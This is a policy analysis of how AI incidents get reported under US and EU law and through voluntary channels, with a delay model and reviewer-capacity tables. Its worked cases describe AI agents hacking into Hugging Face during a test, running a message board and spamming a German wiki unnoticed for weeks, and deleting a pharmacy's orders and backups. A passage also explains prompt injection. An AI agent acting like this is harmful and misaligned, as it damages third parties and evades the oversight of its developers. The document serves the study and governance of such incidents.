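The third condition, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Agents that can hack on their own could do more harm than agents that can't, but most improvements in AI also increase potential harm. Arnold and Llerena think this incident is too far removed from mass casualties to meet the condition clearly.

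They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report. In September, Axios' *Scoop* also reported that the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

Hugging Face could still have used the portal on 16 July, when it published its notice. It had a date and a good description, but it would have had to answer "unknown" to the question about internal use. The correct answer was "yes", which was probably the most important fact about the incident.

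It would have struggled even more to explain why the incident qualified. Since nobody was injured, its only real option was the deception category, and a victim can hardly know whether an unidentified model has deceived an unidentified developer. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires people to know, before they report, facts that reporting is supposed to uncover. Their objection is about developers, but it is stronger for victims, who cannot see the developer's logs.

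Cal OES would therefore have received an account of a hack by an unknown AI, with a weak legal case attached, and would have had no duty to read it. If someone there had read it, the useful next step would have been to ask the large developers whether the agents were theirs. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers to get details like this, and the power to set rules on what reports must contain.

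Hugging Face did better by going to law enforcement, which can at least investigate an intrusion. Prosecution would be harder, because the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clear person to hold responsible.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta, so neither could have applied to OpenAI in July. They require frontier developers to report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but their definition of a critical safety incident is essentially the same as California's, so they probably wouldn't require a report of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face either.

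The shorter deadline would help the pharmacy only a little. If its warning takes 30 days to reach the developer, and the 72 hours start only then, the developer would report by day 33 instead of day 45.

Both laws require developers, but not deployers, hosts or patients, to report incidents. The states may differ on whether those others can report voluntarily and to which office, and the shared definition does not guarantee that both will have a public reporting channel. CalMatters noted that when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a substantial rewrite was already planned to bring it largely into line with California's language. That makes a public channel in New York more likely, but anyone planning to use one would need to check the final text and the state's form.

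Illinois may have a different problem, with sharing information. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict what officials can share from developers' assessments of their internal models, and warn that useful information could be "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Until the two states open their own channels, people there can try California's portal.

### Who is safe from retaliation

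An employee may notice an incident that their employer would prefer not to report. California's whistleblower protection depends on where the person works and on whether they are reporting a breach of the law or only a danger. The table applies LawAI's analysis to people working under California law. LawAI does not directly discuss employees of customers and hosts, so the row for them is an inference from the state's general whistleblower law.

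| Who reports | A suspected breach of the law | A danger without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected, for catastrophic risks only |
| Developer's other employees | Protected | Not protected |
| Employee of a customer or cloud host | Probably protected | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside testing company | Not protected, as a rule | Not protected |

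The general law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach to a government agency. An AWS reviewer in California who believed a developer was hiding a critical safety incident could therefore probably tell Cal OES, and AWS could not lawfully punish them for it.

The reviewer has a weaker case if the developer doesn't know about the incident. A developer breaks the reporting rule only if it discovers an incident and fails to report it in time, so a reviewer who notices first may have no breach to report. The pharmacy's employee has a similar problem, since deleting a shop's orders by mistake is not obviously illegal. The reviewer might still qualify by reasonably believing that the developer knew, but it would be safer to ask a lawyer before sending anything.

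SB 53 protects a developer's safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include Cal OES. A safety engineer who used the public portal to report a danger that broke no law might lose that protection, although the general law would still cover a report that the law had been broken. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate authority.

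Outside testers often have a close view of what goes wrong, but they have the least protection. If a testing company reported one of its clients, SB 53 would not protect it from retaliation by that client. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but could not count on it.

The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a frontier developer "large". A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which probably deters companies more. New York's existing whistleblower law is broader. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

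### Federal bodies

Most of the federal plans announced since September concern what developers should tell the government, so a third party that wants to report an incident has to look for a channel.

According to Axios, the final text of the White House's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. Officials showed the text to companies in early August, but the companies could not photograph or scan it, so outsiders had little chance of learning what it contained.

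On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. These might prevent some incidents, but committing to them does not by itself give a hacked company anyone to contact.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to alert federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Because the process is for labs, victims cannot count on having a form to report through, though nothing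 in that description would stop Michael from adding one.

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the federal document most useful to third parties. It appeared the day after Michael got the job and sets out ten voluntary practices. One, preparing for incidents, includes creating channels through which affected third parties can report to the company. Later practices cover coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

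Under these practices, a victim would report to the company running the agent. That works only if the victim knows which company it is, and the garden centre's owner did not know.

A deployer may have a more direct route. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it says it may also apply to deployers of such agents. The NSA's press release (2026) went further and strongly encouraged all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices. A pharmacy that relied on a powerful agent could reasonably take that as an invitation to report, though none of this obliges the agencies to respond.

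The federal definition would also cover more of what outsiders see. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require injury or a minimum amount of damage. The Hugging Face break-in easily meets it, and so does the pharmacy case if the agent ignored an order to stop.

But the definition treats an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides commands in material that an agent will read. If a malicious customer had put "delete all orders" in a delivery note, the pharmacy would have lost the same orders, but it would have been a different kind of incident. The pharmacy could not tell the two kinds apart from the empty database alone.

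Hacked companies can also report cyber incidents to CISA, whether or not AI is involved. In November, CISA expanded its reporting form to record attackers' methods in more detail, while a rule that would make some reports mandatory was awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA is not part of the AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that its absence could hamper the group's work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

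CISA's absence could also make attribution harder. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim might send its logs to CISA while the developer reported a missing agent through Michael's process. The government could then have both the logs and the report but not know whose agent it was unless someone compared them.

Congress could create a proper federal channel for the public to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would again place the duty on AI companies, requiring them to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would also let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

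An outsider would gain a single national place to report incidents but might lose the state ones, because the bill would override the incident reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, it also had no whistleblower protections, so an employee who used the federal form might have to rely on state law to keep their job. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

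## Other legal duties and voluntary channels

A company that suffers an AI incident may have to report it within a day under laws not written for AI. European and American rules on cyber incidents and lost data mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the harm. They apply in much the same way whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. The online pharmacy whose coding agent deleted its orders doesn't have to report the incident to anyone under the AI Act, but it may have to file two reports under these other laws.

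### What the five laws require

| Law | Who must report | To whom | By when | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including health, energy and cloud computing | National cyber response team or another national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
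| GDPR (EU personal data) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours, if feasible | In force; 96 hours proposed |
| DORA (EU finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classing the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; two later reports | In force since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU products) | Makers of software and connected devices | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72, then a final report | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |
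| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Organisations that the final rule will name | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet binding |

NIS2, which Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) reproduces alongside proposed changes, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an incident doesn't have to involve an attacker. An organisation must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to other people.

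EU health law counts dispensing medicines as healthcare, so a pharmacy with 50 or more employees probably falls under NIS2. Losing several hundred orders and the backups, with a patient in hospital as a result, would very likely be serious enough to report. The pharmacy would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of realising this. The deadline doesn't depend on knowing that an AI system was involved, so the pharmacy would have to report on time even if it blamed a careless employee, as it did in the slow version of the story.

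NIS2 also covers the big cloud companies, but only for problems with their own services. Under European Commission rules from 2024, a cloud provider must report an incident if its service is completely down for more than 30 minutes. If a model wrecks a customer's database while the AWS machines running it work properly, the cloud service has worked as intended, so AWS probably has nothing to report. NIS2 adds no new duty for the AWS reviewer who reads flagged prompts or, in most cases, for a small business like the garden centre.

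The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, has no such size limit. Its definition of a breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as well as theft. The pharmacy's deleted orders contained names, addresses and prescriptions, so their deletion would probably count. The pharmacy would then have to notify the data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the software company was handling the data on the pharmacy's behalf and noticed first, it would have to tell the pharmacy without undue delay.

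A 2025 European Commission proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, require notice only of high-risk breaches, and let companies send reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA through a single EU entry point (Bird & Bird, *Digital Omnibus package*). In October 2026 the member states backed the 96 hours (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), but they want a portal in each country instead of one for the whole EU (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The proposal was still going through the legislative process on 3 December (Pliauškaitė, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). It would not change who has to report under NIS2, or when (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*).

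A single form would save the pharmacy some work during an incident. The higher GDPR threshold is less welcome, because many AI accidents are likely to begin as small breaches that nobody would class as high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act binds the maker of a product, who is usually not the one harmed. Makers must report flaws that someone is actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Freshfields explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

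The word "malicious" could make it unclear whether the reporting duty applies when an AI agent exploits a flaw. The duty did not exist in July, when OpenAI told JFrog about the server flaw that one of OpenAI's own agents had apparently exploited. If the same thing happened now, JFrog would have 24 hours to decide whether an agent that was only trying to finish a test is a malicious actor. JFrog would be wise to report the flaw within that time even if it is unsure.

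In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) still has no final rule after four years. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino.

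The draft rule was not public when it went to the White House, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Many commenters on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) looked for hints of CISA's intentions in its June public meetings. A hospital or power company therefore can't yet be sure whether it will be covered. For now, CIRCIA requires no one to report, and only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

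### Who reads these reports

Under these laws, reports go to people whose job is to respond. A national cyber response team, or CSIRT, helps organisations contain attacks and warns others. Under NIS2, the team or authority that receives an early warning must reply without undue delay, and within 24 hours if possible. It must give initial feedback and, if asked, advice on limiting the damage. The AI Act does not guarantee deployers a comparable response.

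Warnings can also cross borders automatically. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when a maker reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, the first national team passes the report without delay to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA sees it at the same time. The teams may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. They also share some of the information with market surveillance authorities. By contrast, the ambulance service's warning could reach Spain promptly while Portugal waited.

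CISA works on a similar principle. When the agency launched its new reporting form in November, its acting cybersecurity head, Chris Butera, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". CISA hopes the form will help it connect reports that would otherwise look like separate incidents.

But the people filling in these forms may never mention AI. According to Mascellino, people use CISA's form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An intruding agent fits well enough under hacking. The pharmacy's own agent fits none of these categories unless it counts as an insider, which is a poor description of a program following a badly worded instruction. A careful reporter can explain what happened in the description, but an analyst searching for similar cases has to guess which words other reporters used.

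European authorities have been standardising their incident reporting forms, which gave them a chance to ask about AI. National authorities and the Commission agreed on common NIS2 templates on 26 May (the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026)). Two weeks later the EU's data protection authorities adopted a draft template for personal data breaches and opened it for comment until 5 August (Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR Reporting Templates* (2026)). The templates are meant to save companies work, which tends to discourage extra questions. In finance, the DORA template offers broad causes such as malicious action, process failure, system failure and human error. An AI agent's mistake could reasonably be filed under any of the last three.

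The volume of notifications makes unlabelled cases hard to find. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 personal data breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. If ten of a day's notifications involved the same faulty agent at ten companies, in several countries and recorded under different causes, probably no one would notice the connection.

The other weakness is that cybersecurity laws were never meant to deal with harmful outputs from a system that is secure and running normally. A recruitment system can reject applicants by ethnicity, or a chatbot can give a diabetic dangerous advice, without any breach or outage. The ambulance system that ranked callers by accent had neither.

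### Two banks, 300 customers each

Suppose two banks in the same EU country each have 400,000 customers. The first bank uses an AI agent to process payment requests. One day the agent misreads a new file format and sends 300 payments, averaging €200, to the wrong accounts. Staff notice within hours, switch the agent off and correct everything by evening. The mistake costs the bank €60,000 in payments and €20,000 in staff time and compensation.

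At the second bank, an outside agent breaks into the payment system on the same day and copies the records of 300 customers but moves no money.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers both events. It includes payment incidents whether or not computers caused them, so the first bank cannot argue that its agent had permission to make transfers and that no security failed. But a bank only has to report incidents that it classes as major. If the incident has affected a critical service, such as payments, it is major if it also crosses two thresholds. These include:

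- affecting more than 10% of the customers who use the service;
- lasting more than 24 hours;
- costing the bank more than €100,000;
- drawing press coverage or repeated complaints.

The first bank's mistake affected fewer than 0.1% of customers, lasted less than a day and cost €80,000. Even if some customers complained, it would cross only one threshold, so the bank probably doesn't have to tell its financial supervisor. It might have to notify the data protection authority if the misdirected payments showed strangers whose salary or rent they were, but that notice would describe 300 small privacy breaches and might not mention the agent.

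The second bank must report its break-in. Successful, malicious and unauthorised access to a critical service counts as a major incident as soon as it may lead to data losses, even if it crosses only one of the thresholds or none. The bank must report within four hours of classifying the incident as major and, normally, within 24 hours of noticing the break-in. Under the GDPR, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the records would help someone commit fraud, it must also warn the customers.

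So the supervisor hears about the theft by Wednesday and may never hear about the transfers, even though the first bank knows far more about the AI involved. That bank has the agent's name, its supplier's phone number and, if it kept them, the logs of every call to the model. The report the law requires comes from the second bank, which has only a suspicion and a list of network addresses.

The thresholds work badly for faults that many companies share. If 30 banks bought the same agent and each had the same incident, customers would lose track of €1.8 million in 9,000 payments, but every bank would be below the threshold. Only the agent's supplier would be likely to see a pattern. DORA lets banks ask someone else to file for them, and the European Commission designed the reporting template to allow for this. A supplier that filed for several banks would be well placed to connect their incidents,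 but banks only have to report major ones.

The rules for American banks leave a similar gap. Federal banking regulators require notice within 36 hours of an incident that materially disrupts a bank's operations or its service to a material part of its customers. That rule covers accidents too, but 300 wrong payments would be unlikely to meet its threshold.

### Telling the developer

Someone with no legal duty to report an incident can still do so. The developer is the obvious place to start because it may be able to find the exchange and fix the model. Developers publish contacts for safety complaints and usually separate ones for security flaws. No general law requires them to answer, and the report reaches a public authority only if the developer forwards it or has its own reporting duty.

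Some developers run bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a security flaw and reports it under the programme's rules. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 that paid up to $20,000, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. At launch, the programme excluded complaints about what the model wrote, because a company often can't fix a model's behaviour the way it can patch a server. OpenAI directed people to a separate form for those complaints. The exclusion meant that the best-organised channel didn't accept reports of most problems that users notice.

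In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for methods that reliably defeated certain safeguards on its models. This is closer to what AI safety needs, but it pays skilled people to look for flaws, which is very different from hearing from a pharmacist who runs into one at work.

Under coordinated disclosure, an older practice from computer security, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time to fix it and then publishes. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days.

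Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), argue that AI needs its own version of this practice. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, with fields such as the model version and the time of the exchange. They want developers to open disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. They also propose a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected developer, because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

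The proposal would have suited the testing failures of 2026, when faults at one contractor affected four developers' models. It would help the garden centre's owner much less, because flaw disclosure works best when the finder can identify the model and reproduce the misbehaviour, and she can do neither. Waiting 90 days also makes sense for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but not for an agent that is still deleting listings.

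### Response teams and public records

The shop owner would do better with a national response team if she traded in the EU. Article 30 of NIS2 lets organisations outside the directive's scope voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near misses. Countries must handle these reports under the same procedure as compulsory ones, though they may deal with the compulsory ones first. The owner does not need to name a model or allege that anyone broke the law. She can report that something logged in at 2:10 and changed 600 prices, and the team may know that it also logged in to three other shops' systems.

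In the United States, CISA opened an online portal in 2024 that lets people save and update a report and share it with colleagues or clients, so a small firm's security contractor can help file it. CISA promises no reply time comparable to the one in NIS2.

Anyone can report an alleged harm or near harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, a public collection now run by a non-profit organisation. Reports usually link to a news story, and editors check them and publish those that meet their criteria. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up 56% on the year before but fewer than the breach notifications Europe's data protection authorities receive in an average day.

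The OECD's AI incidents monitor relies mainly on software that collects and sorts news stories from around the world, so it is unlikely to include an event that no journalist has covered. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items that an incident report could contain, seven of them compulsory. Governments and companies can base their forms on the framework, but it is not a channel for submitting reports.

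A public record should be accurate, consistent and easy to search, and it can wait a month for an editor. An alert has to reach a particular person who can stop the damage, and it may be useful even if half of it is wrong. If the German wiki's moderator had sent the AI Incident Database a note in early June, researchers might have found the agents sooner, but the note would not have stopped anything that month unless OpenAI had been reading the database.

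Developers that follow the EU's code might be reading the public record, so it can serve as an alert, though a slow and rather unreliable one. For an outsider who does not know whom to tell, it is better than nothing.

### The developers' own arrangement

Developers have a private way to warn each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. By May 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were taking part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They share three kinds of information:

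- weaknesses in models, such as ways round their safeguards;
- threats to the models, such as attempts to steal them;
- worrying capabilities, including hacking and acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not give the number of exchanges or the response times, so it is hard to judge how much the arrangement achieves.

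For an outsider, the main problem is gaining access. Hugging Face is not on the list of participants. If it had been able to send the six companies the server name and the outside account from its logs, OpenAI could have searched for both and perhaps recognised its own agents some days sooner. The agreement may not cover such a message, because it describes threats as attacks on models rather than attacks by them. The message would have had to count as information about a dangerous capability.

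No authority automatically receives what the members share, either. In May the forum was only exploring how to share information with governments. In its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum).

The forum thinks that near misses and other minor events belong in voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting mandates would overwhelm officials with reports and make companies less open with one another. The first point is fair, since 363 notifications a day is a lot for officials to handle. But under a voluntary system the forum's members would decide which near misses to share, and none of the outsiders who noticed the 2026 incidents belongs to the forum.

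| Channel | Who may submit | What happens next | Must anyone reply? | Does a responding agency receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety or security contact | Anyone | The developer decides whether to investigate | No general duty | Only if the developer passes it on |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | Staff test the flaw and may pay | Only as the programme promises | Only if the developer passes it on |
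| Coordinated flaw disclosure | The person who found the flaw | The maker gets time to fix it before publication | No general duty | Sometimes, if a response team coordinates |
| National response team in the EU | Any organisation | Advice, and possibly warnings to others | Yes, but compulsory reports may come first | Yes |
| CISA's portal | Any organisation | Analysts compare it with other reports | No fixed deadline | Yes |
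| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors check and may publish it | No | No |
| OECD monitor | Mainly fed by news reports | Software sorts and publishes it | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Participating companies | Other participants can use it for safety work | No public commitment | Not automatically |

### Why outsiders keep quiet

Even a company that has found the right channel may decide not to use it, most obviously because of legal exposure. If the pharmacy reports its deletion, the data protection authority may ask why a coding agent could reach both the orders and the backups. The pharmacy would face fewer questions if it blamed an employee's mistake. Under the GDPR, fines for poor security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

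Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, and a voluntary report cannot bring it extra obligations, though the facts in the report may still embarrass it. In the United States, a federal programme can protect information from disclosure when companies submit it to CISA. These protections are probably enough for a company that did little wrong but far from enough for one whose lawyers expect a lawsuit.

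Researchers have a different legal problem, because finding a flaw often means breaking a developer's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue researchers. This would help people who look for flaws but do little for a customer who discovers one after losing a database.

Contracts are another obstacle to reporting, both for cloud hosts and for testing companies that have promised not to discuss a client's results. Voluntary channels can offer confidentiality, but they can't release anyone from a contract. A legal duty to report can make things easier for a host, which can then tell an angry customer that it had no choice instead of having to explain why it volunteered.

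Reporting an incident can also damage a deployer's reputation. If a shop admits that its AI lost several hundred orders, customers may worry that it will lose theirs. Confidential reports to a response team reduce this risk. The AI Incident Database cannot offer the same protection, even to a deployer that reports itself anonymously, because its public entries name the organisation alleged to have deployed the system.

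The Frontier Model Forum sees the same fears among developers. It warns that companies will share less information if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or reporting duties, and it recommends keeping information sharing separate from reporting. The concern is real, because another company's message could start a developer's reporting deadline under the EU code. But if the rule ignored knowledge gained this way, a developer that heard about a serious incident from a competitor would have no deadline until it heard from someone else. That delay would be very bad for the people harmed.

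Perhaps the most common reason for not reporting is that it doesn't benefit the reporter. Suppose the pharmacy has restored what it can and switched the agent off. A proper report would take an engineer and a lawyer a day and cost €1,500. Suppose also that 20 other customers each have a 5% chance of suffering the same deletion, which would cost €40,000 each time. A report that prevented it would save those customers €40,000 in total, on average, but would save the pharmacy nothing.

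Bounties pay the finder some of that money, but generally for reporting flaws rather than damage. A response team's advice is also useful, but mainly during the incident. By the time the pharmacy works out that the agent caused the incident, it no longer needs the advice, and the 20 other customers still don't know that they need the report.

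## How long a warning takes to reach an agency that can act

If the pharmacy does report the deletion, the warning helps the agent's 20 other customers only if someone who can act receives it before those customers lose their own data. The delay has up to five parts. Someone has to notice the harm, and someone has to connect it with an AI system and the company behind it. That person has to tell the developer, the provider or an authority. The recipient has to assess the report and, if it cannot act, pass the report to a responding agency, such as a regulator that can order a recall.

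Laws on AI incidents set deadlines mainly for telling and assessing, and none for noticing or attribution.

### Adding up the delay

Suppose that in March 2028 the Spanish ambulance service's new dispatch system ranks a caller too low, and the caller survives but spends a week in hospital. Under Article 73, the provider has up to 15 days to report serious harm to health, the longest limit in the article. Suppose also that the caller's complaint takes ten days to arrive and the service needs another 20 days to trace the late ambulance to the ranking, the same time the pharmacy needed in its slower scenario.

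The table gives two totals for this case, one if the provider answers and one if it doesn't. The other columns show the Hugging Face break-in and a report from a member of the public to Cal OES. "Law" marks a legal maximum, "draft" a limit in the European Commission's unfinished guidance, "actual" a date on record, and "assumed" a guess.

| Part of the delay | EU deployer, provider answers | EU deployer, provider silent | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Public report to Cal OES |
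|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 days (assumed) | 10 days (assumed) | 2 to 4 days (actual) | 10 days (assumed) |
| Attribution | 20 days (assumed) | 20 days (assumed) | 5 to 7 days (actual) | 20 days (assumed) |
| Telling the developer or authority | 1 day (draft) | 2 days (draft) | Law enforcement knew by 16 July, before attribution (actual) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Assessment by the recipient | 15 days (law) | 13 days (the rest of the 15, law) | Not public | No limit |
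| Handover to a responding agency | None needed | None needed | Not public | No limit |
| Total | 46 days | 45 days | 9 days to attribution, then unknown | 31 days plus an open-ended wait |
| Time for the agency to take measures | 7 more days (law) | 7 more days (law) | No limit | No limit |

Under these assumptions, noticing and attribution take 30 of the 52 or 53 days in both EU columns. The limits for everything after attribution add up to 23 days at most, so noticing and attribution make up most of the total only if together they take longer than that. If the service checked its rankings every night and found the error within three days, the provider's 15 days would be the longest part. Cutting those 15 days to 72 hours, the limit in New York and Illinois from 2027, would save 12 of the 53 days.

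If the provider does not reply, the total is a day shorter. Under the draft guidance, the ambulance service then takes over the provider's duties, and its 15 days began when it identified the incident, earlier than the provider's would have. The service could also file much sooner, and if it did so on day 2, the authority would have to take measures by day 9. A provider that promptly replies "we are looking into it" could delay the same measures until day 23.

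The ambulance service's own notice should reach the authority within a day or so in either case. But under the EU AI Act, the authority's seven days to take measures start when the provider notifies it, so the early warning doesn't set a deadline for the authority to act.

### The Hugging Face dates

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the break-in to 11 July, a date its editors inferred from the victim's account. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means between the 13th and the 15th. OpenAI made the connection on the 20th. Detection and attribution together took nine days, and attribution took most of that time, whichever day Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

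Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, so a responding agency had the warning within five days of the break-in. What the agencies did with it is not public. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, it declined to comment. The White House's cyber office had not answered similar questions when the article appeared on 23 July. The last two parts of the delay are therefore not publicly known, even for one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year.

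California's view emerged later, on 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI's public statement, when a deputy director at Cal OES told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The state's Attorney General has announced an inquiry into the case. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, so a lack of reports to Cal OES would not show that no incidents had occurred.

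OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents, but doing so took time even after attribution. It blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July. It did not complete containment until 29 July, when it shut down another version from the same model family that it had missed.

A warning can also fail to reach the right people within one company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the server break-in on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board, which another team had noticed in late May. About eight weeks passed between when that team noticed the board and 20 July. A law that starts the deadline when "the developer" becomes aware has to specify whether one team's knowledge counts.

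Attribution can take far longer than it did for Hugging Face. On the German wiki, the moderator noticed spam after nine days, and the public report came 94 days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, counts more than 15,000 edits and describes them as undetected until late August, which is true only if deleting them as spam doesn't count as detection. Some of the 94 days were a delay in disclosure rather than attribution, because OpenAI knew before the public did. Even so, a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped the moderator in June.

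### A report with no deadline for review

The Cal OES column cannot have a total, because the office may leave a public report unread. If staff read the public reports once a month, a report would wait about 15 days on average. If they read them only when preparing the annual summary, it could wait a year. Cal OES would then have to decide, again with no deadline, whether to pass the report to an agency with stronger powers. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports stay in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit.

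Even a Cal OES analyst who read a public report promptly would have little recent material to compare it with. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large frontier developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The latest summary might be almost three months old when the report arrived.

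Sending a warning across borders adds another step. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the AI Office share confidential information with other countries, including with an American agency that needs it, only under a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States invest in one. Negotiating it after an incident would probably take longer than everything else in the table.

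### Finding the serious reports

How long assessment takes depends largely on how many other reports are waiting. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly as many as OpenAI has, would receive 12,000 reports a week if one user in 100,000 sent one. If one report in 1,000 described something serious, 12 of those reports would be serious. At five minutes each, reading all 12,000 would take 1,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for 25 people.

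Nobody has published good figures for either assumption, so the table varies both by a factor of ten in each direction.

| Users who report each week | Reports a week | Full-time readers | Serious reports, if 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 25 | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 250 | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |

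The reporting rate determines how many readers the service needs, but the number of reports they must read to find a serious one depends only on the share of reports that are serious. That number averages 100, 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the share. At five minutes per report, finding one serious report takes one person about a day of work in the best case and 21 weeks in the worst.

The two assumptions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a publicity campaign raises the number of reports from 12,000 to 120,000, but most of the new ones are minor complaints and serious reports only double, from 12 to 24. Staff would then have to read an average of 5,000 reports to find a serious one, instead of 1,000. The campaign would still be worthwhile if the service could read them all, since 12 more people with serious problems would have come forward.

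A team that is too small falls behind quickly. Five readers get through 2,400 reports a week. If 12,000 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 9,600 a week and reaches 96,000 after ten weeks. A serious report that arrives then and waits its turn will go unread for about 40 weeks.

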